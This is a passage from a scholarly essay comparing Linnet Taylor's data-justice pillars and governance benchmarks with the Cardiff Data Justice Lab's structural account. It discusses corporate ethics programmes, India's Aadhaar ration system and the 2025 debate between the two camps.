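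In theory, a public trust supports public goods well because it treats data as infrastructure for everyone. But Lopez Solano and colleagues warn that the investment needed may be hard to sustain, and a trust that ran short of money could end up renting its computing from the companies it was supposed to replace.

Whether the trust meets the other benchmarks largely depends on how it works in practice. A street trader without residence papers may appear in a city's data on movement, but she is unlikely to come to a public meeting about it. If the trust consults only registered residents, it fails on inclusiveness. To be contestable, the trust would need to do more than consult people before it opens. It would have to give the trader a safe way to object later if, for example, the police asked for the data. A city can easily overlook global responsibility because its trust exists to serve local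 people, but this benchmark would matter if the trust shared data with firms abroad or if other cities copied its rules.

Changing who runs the arrangement does not remove these problems. In a data collaborative, companies and public bodies pool their data under an independent third party, but Lopez Solano and colleagues argue that the companies can still control much of what the third party decides. They add that outside Europe, large technology companies have used the idea of data trusts to gain control over data with public value. They think a trust is worth having only if it is tied to a specific public goal, such as fair access to housing, and someone enforces that goal.

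### From a person's freedoms to an institution's design

The benchmarks are standards for institutions, whereas the pillars mostly describe what a person should be able to do. In the case of the school that insists on WhatsApp, the wrong under the pillars is that a parent cannot refuse. Under the benchmark on public infrastructure, a public school's dependence on a private company's network is also a problem, and would be even if every parent were happy to use it.

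The change also gives groups a role. Lopez Solano and colleagues point out that data systems affect people collectively, while the law mostly leaves claims to individuals. They suggest that associations, municipalities and other local bodies share oversight with the overburdened central authorities. These bodies could notice harms that affect thousands of people but are too small for any one person to take to court.

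None of the questions that define the four benchmarks mentions privacy, so someone who wants to stay out of a database would have to base her case on the right to refuse, which is part of contestability. The 2017 framework explicitly includes that interest, which is a good reason to keep using its pillars alongside the benchmarks.

### Later uses of the pillars

Researchers in several fields have adopted the pillars, usually with additions. *Data justice and data solidarity* ties them more closely to Sen by treating each pillar as a support for certain functionings, or achievements, which can in turn give rise to capabilities such as participation and inclusion. Sen usually describes a capability as the opportunity to achieve a functioning, so this reverses his order, but it is plausible. Being on the electoral register, for example, gives someone the opportunity to vote. The article also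 argues that any ideal of data justice must take account of existing discrimination, and it pairs justice with solidarity.

*User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance Among Adults*, a review of research on people aged 50 and over, recommends the pillars as a basis for regulating companies that sell home monitoring devices. It combines them with "ethical by-design" development, in which older people, nurses and caregivers help to shape the product. The second pillar fits this setting well, because an elderly man may accept sensors in his bedroom mainly to reassure his children. The review does not test whether the framework would protect people in his position.

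Santoro, Chandrasekhar and Milan (2026) draw on both Taylor and the Cardiff researchers in *Open data meets data justice*, which is about the datasets governments publish for anyone to use. They take up Taylor's concern with visibility and with people's control over how they engage with technology. They add "social equity", a term from the study of public administration for the fair distribution of public resources, opportunities and treatment. The resulting concept, "open data justice", is meant for officials who decide what data to collect and release. Their examples include health and environmental datasets that the US government reportedly altered or removed early in the second Trump administration, some of which referred to women or LGBTQ people. These groups risked dropping out of the public record. Taylor's first pillar covers this harm as well as the unavoidable visibility that much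 of the writing on surveillance discusses.

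## Where the two accounts agree and disagree

Taylor and the Cardiff researchers agree that privacy deserves protection but is too narrow a basis for judging data systems. A company can strip every name from a dataset and still use it to decide which neighbourhoods get worse offers. Neither Taylor nor Dencik thinks removing the names makes this harmless. They made the point together in a 2020 paper about what technology companies use ethics for.

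### A joint study of company ethics

For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), Taylor and Dencik drew on fieldwork from 2014 to 2019. They observed and interviewed people at mobile network operators and data consultancies, and took part in public events on data ethics. They also interviewed eight or nine campaigners, company employees and academics specifically about ethics programmes (both numbers appear in the paper). All of them lived or worked in Europe.

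Dencik and Taylor found that company codes mostly cover "micro-ethics", the conduct of individual employees, rather than which projects the company takes on. Everyone involved in a harmful project can therefore claim to have followed the rules. For example, Cambridge Analytica and Global Science Research together used Facebook data to target American voters in 2016, and people at each said they had done their own part with due regard for privacy and research ethics.

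Palantir had an outside board of privacy scholars and an internal privacy team. Courtney Bowman, who co-directed the team, said its work helped the company hire graduates who would otherwise have refused to consider it. When the researchers asked whether either body could veto any of Palantir's activities, he replied, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto."

Taylor and Dencik also noticed that ethics guidelines tend to appear when a company's reputation is suffering and regulation looks possible. Javier Ruiz of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, told them that much of the debate was about "how do we avoid regulation". They cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He told the European Parliament that the group had spent months working out "non-negotiable red lines" for AI, and that its industry members then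 insisted on removing those words from the document.

Most of this evidence about companies' motives comes from their critics, and a few interviews cannot show how common the motives are. But Metzinger described a meeting he took part in, and Bowman spoke for his own company. The researchers also report a case that went better, at least for a time. The ethics committee at DeepMind Health, a Google subsidiary, could hire outside investigators, and its members signed no confidentiality agreements. The committee publicly questioned whether patient data would be kept from Google. It ended in 2018, the year Google absorbed the subsidiary.

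Taylor and Dencik conclude that ethical reflection has to come before a decision, and that the people doing it must be free to decide against the project. They write that without attention to politics, much of data ethics amounts to "selecting new wallpaper for a building that is on fire". They call for enforceable regulation and direct involvement of the communities a system affects. They support this by combining Taylor's work on group privacy with the Cardiff view that datafication extends older injustices.

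The paper explicitly endorses no ethical theory, which may have made it easier to write together. Its authors could agree on what was wrong with company ethics without deciding what a just use of data would be.

### Four points of comparison

| | The Cardiff account | Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Social structures and the struggles against them | People's freedoms |
| Main theorist | Nancy Fraser | Amartya Sen |
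| Main remedy | Political mobilisation | Better governance of data |
| Is just data attainable? | Left open | By degrees, and never finally |

A case that Taylor and Dencik mention briefly shows how the two accounts' starting points differ. A factory used an AI system to measure how fast its production-line workers performed a task, and those it judged slower than average lost their jobs. Taylor's pillars focus on the worker and whether she knew about the measurement, could refuse it and could challenge the result. A Cardiff researcher would look first at the employer's power to dismiss people on this basis. Unless everyone works at the same speed, somebody will always be below average, so people would still lose their jobs even if the system were perfectly accurate. The right to correct a wrong score is valuable, but it would not protect these workers.

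The choice between Fraser and Sen matters less than it seems to, since Dencik also draws on Sen's interest in reducing injustice. But the two theorists give different reasons for optimism about public debate. Taylor shares Sen's hope for public reasoning, but if datafication has made justice "abnormal" in Fraser's sense, a debate between refugees and the company that stores their fingerprints could fail before it reaches any question of freedom. Taylor's plan to look for shared concerns through fieldwork before any debate begins is a partial answer.

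On remedies, Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero put their hopes in solidarity among people who share an experience of injustice, and they do not think fair institutions can simply deliver justice "from above". Their examples include campaigners in Britain who challenged an algorithm that singled out disabled people for benefit fraud checks, and the Indigenous Data Sovereignty movement. This movement organises around a demand about governance, that Indigenous peoples should decide how others collect and use data about them. Taylor says that governance must be built from the bottom up as well as the top down, and she expects the pressure for justice to come from activism, civil society, law and academia. The two accounts differ in emphasis, which matters when a group with little money must choose between training organisers and responding to a government consultation.

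Taylor is also less hopeful about just data than her framework for governing it might suggest. In her 2019 interview, she observes that imbalances of power are still growing despite data protection laws, privacy treaties, research ethics and activism. She thinks the greatest obstacle may be the belief that anyone has found the answer, because technologies that seem good now may be turned against people once they become valuable enough. Neither she nor Dencik and colleagues, who wondered in 2019 whether "data justice" was an oxymoron, describe a finished, just system.

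The two accounts differ over the risks of partial reform. Suppose a welfare agency lets claimants appeal against their risk scores. On Taylor's account this is an incomplete gain, while on the more critical Cardiff reading, the appeals may make the scoring look acceptable and so help it survive. Which view is more convincing depends on the effects of the appeals. Taylor's view looks better if successful appeals lead the agency to drop the scores, but the critics have a point if officials cite the appeals procedure whenever someone criticises the scores.

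### Is Taylor's account individualist?

Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero place Taylor close to ethics and data governance. They describe her pillars as a way of finding ethical paths through a world of data, and contrast such approaches with mobilisation. They credit her with taking both the benefits and the harms of data seriously, and say that some of her pillars have since moved into debates about data trusts. Placing her near governance fits her aim of finding principles for it. But they discuss her immediately after the criticism that data ethics reduces large problems to "individualistic moral assessments", and a reader could easily conclude that the criticism applies to her.

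In her 2025 article on collectivity, Dencik attacks the individualism of policymakers, companies and campaigners. She does not mention Taylor's pillars, and her evidence on company ethics comes partly from the paper she and Taylor wrote together.

The charge arguably still applies to Taylor. Her pillars mostly describe what one person should be able to do, but one person's freedom can depend on what everyone else chooses. If nearly all drivers let an insurer track their cars in return for a discount, the insurer may start to treat the few who refuse as bad risks. Each driver has chosen freely, but refusing has become expensive. A list of individual freedoms provides no way to weigh the interests of drivers who want the discount against those of drivers who do not want to be tracked.

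But Taylor does not ask individuals to solve such problems, as her wariness of "data literacy" shows. She is also critical of data protection, which she says serves both to protect people from harm and to "facilitate and shape markets". She thinks policymakers focus mostly on markets. When the G20 group of large economies considered discussing data protection, she thought its members were concerned about a multi-billion-dollar market rather than imbalances of power. Dencik similarly criticizes European policy, which she says creates markets and then corrects them.

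The charge therefore applies to Taylor's view of what matters, which is how individual lives go, but not to her view of who should act. Someone can believe that a factory safety rule exists for each worker's sake and still think that only a government or a union can secure it.

### Aadhaar and the ration shop

India's biometric database, Aadhaar, shows what each account contributes. The government gives everyone who enrols a 12-digit number, records their ten fingerprints and scans both irises. Nandan Nilekani, a former head of the technology company Infosys, founded the scheme. Taylor thinks it was meant from the start to do more than deliver welfare more efficiently, since records on a whole population could also change how business drives social and political change.

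In September 2018 India's Supreme Court ruled on a challenge to Aadhaar. Taylor focuses on the complaint that companies could use the database to demand access to records that people also needed for welfare. She sees this as a question of whether the state may legitimately make its citizens visible in this way, though campaigners often have to present it as one of data protection. She attributes to the court a warning that linking biometrics to SIM cards poses "grave threats to individual privacy, liberty and autonomy", but the words appear to come from Justice D. Y. Chandrachud's dissent. The majority also rejected the SIM card rule and stopped companies from demanding Aadhaar, but it let the government keep requiring it for subsidies.

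That left the ration shops unchanged. According to Seminar's *Seeing the poor*, the petitioners had argued that distributing welfare this way required several "fragile technologies" to work at once, from the fingerprint reader to the mobile network.

Masiero and Das (2019) studied those shops just before the ruling for *Datafying anti-poverty programmes*. Between April and August 2018 they interviewed 42 people in Bangalore and the rural district of Kolar, including shop owners, workers and buyers of subsidised food. Buyers had to scan a fingerprint before the shop could release their rice or wheat. The government wanted the scans to stop theft. By one estimate, 40–50% of the food never reached the poor, often because dealers sold it on the open market. Dealers told the researchers that the new system made this much harder.

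The system was less good at helping people it wrongly turned away. Fingerprints wear down with age and manual work, so old people, farmers and builders had particular trouble. One man said the machine never recognised him, and that while his wife was away he had to buy food at full price on credit. Migrants could collect their rations only from the shop where they had registered, which for some meant a long journey and the loss of a day's wages. Few people objected to handing over their biometrics, because they needed the food. One woman said, "If I can get ration, it's ok."

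Masiero and Das also found that none of the ration recipients they spoke to knew of the government's larger plan to replace rations with cash by combining Aadhaar with bank accounts and mobile phones. When asked, all of them preferred food. A woman in Kolar said the men in her house would spend the money on drink.

There are several faults here by the standard of Taylor's pillars, although her own comments were mainly about companies. The state can reasonably know who is entitled to food, but a hungry person should not have to depend on a fingerprint reader to get it. The failures also fall more heavily on old people and manual workers, which is discrimination even if unintended. Her approach would support a paper alternative in every shop, a quick way to complain and a ban on commercial use of the records.

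The Cardiff reading has to be reconstructed from the lab's general method and its short summary of Masiero and Das. It would start further back, with the 1997 decision to restrict the cheapest food to households below the poverty line. The scheme had previously been open to everyone. Officials now needed data to separate the poor from everyone else, and each improvement in the data made it easier to narrow the scheme. A perfect fingerprint reader would let more people collect their rations but also bring the move to cash closer. On this reading, recipients mainly need a say in whether they receive food or money, and an organisation strong enough to make the government listen.

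Taylor's remedies would help the man with worn fingerprints sooner, but the Cardiff reading better explains why he might lose his rations even after someone fixed the machine. The Cardiff reading has more difficulty with the stolen food, because the old paper system also failed poor people and better records seem to have helped. Taylor's account handles this better because it counts the benefits of visibility. The interviews cannot show how often the machines failed across India, but they do show that preventing theft and feeding everyone who is entitled are separate tasks.

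### The exchange of 2025

The two sides debated each other directly in the journal *Dialogues on Digital Society*, starting with the January 2025 paper in which Taylor and colleagues proposed their four benchmarks. They wanted to test whether existing ways of governing data and AI "genuinely redistribute power", a question that also mattered to the Cardiff researchers.

Dencik's commentary, *What role can governance play in data justice* (2025), followed in April. She grants that the benchmarks are "ambitious and considered" and could serve as an important vision for the field, but objects that they come at a time when powerful interests openly push for AI to develop without restraint. These interests have marginalised proposals for governance, especially those that would let people resist or refuse. She thinks the benchmarks will be meaningful only if they take account of this and connect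 with political mobilisation.

In a second commentary, Hintz, of the Cardiff lab, credits Taylor's team with combining separate criticisms of data governance into one framework that people can apply. He accepts that institutions such as data cooperatives can expose harmful uses of data and involve the people affected, but doubts that they are enough when a government such as Britain's promises to "turbocharge AI" and remove any obstacles to its growth. He wants citizens to have influence at every level, from the choice of a single system to the norms behind policy, but concedes that the citizens' juries he favours seldom get to make the decision.

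Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) replied in September with *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*. They consider whether the "AI wars" have made data governance obsolete. They acknowledge that it has limitations and that others have captured it, and they look for arguments for contesting both. They also concede something in the title, since the January paper's title had said only that governing AI meant governing data. The new title is close to Hintz's closing remark that governing AI means governing "established power structures" and people.

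By the end of the exchange, neither side was defending governance or mobilisation alone, and the remaining question was which had to come first in practice. A movement that wins influence before working out its demands may get a weak law, and a well-designed benchmark will change little if nobody can make a government adopt it.

### Works that draw on both

A team at the Alan Turing Institute combined the two accounts in its work for the Global Partnership on AI, which organised data justice around six pillars: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. On access, the team tells readers to start from existing patterns of disadvantage and their root causes, as the Cardiff lab would, and then to ask what people are actually able to do, as Taylor would.

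This makes the six pillars a good checklist, since someone who uses all of them is unlikely to overlook either kind of problem. They are less helpful when the problems compete for money. A city can improve access by buying tablets for poor households, and it may find this much easier than dealing with the reasons those households are poor.

Akbari is more critical of the field as a whole. She sorts conceptions of data justice into five groups, based on social justice, capabilities, structures, "sphere transgression" and abnormal justice. Sphere transgression happens when success in one area of life, such as commerce, gives someone power in another, such as health care. Taylor draws on Sen, so she fits most naturally in the capabilities group, though her worry about companies taking over public functions also fits sphere transgression. The Cardiff account has features of the other three groups.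 This overlap suggests that the groups are more useful for describing arguments than for classifying authors.

Akbari's main objection is that many proposals for participation offer people a choice between leaving a system and speaking up within it, which she calls "exit" and "voice" after the economist Albert Hirschman. Taylor's right to withdraw from a database is a form of exit, and Hintz's citizens' juries are a form of voice. Akbari argues that such proposals rest on the assumption that people decide freely and are unchanged by datafication, whereas she thinks datafication inherently dehumanises them. She turns instead to postcolonial theory and to Paulo Freire, whose ideas about education Taylor also cites, in the hope that digital literacy could become a way for oppressed people to reclaim their humanity. Masiero and Das's findings on ration shops give her objection some support. The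 people they met could not leave the system without giving up cheap food, and they could hardly speak up about a move to cash that they had never heard of.
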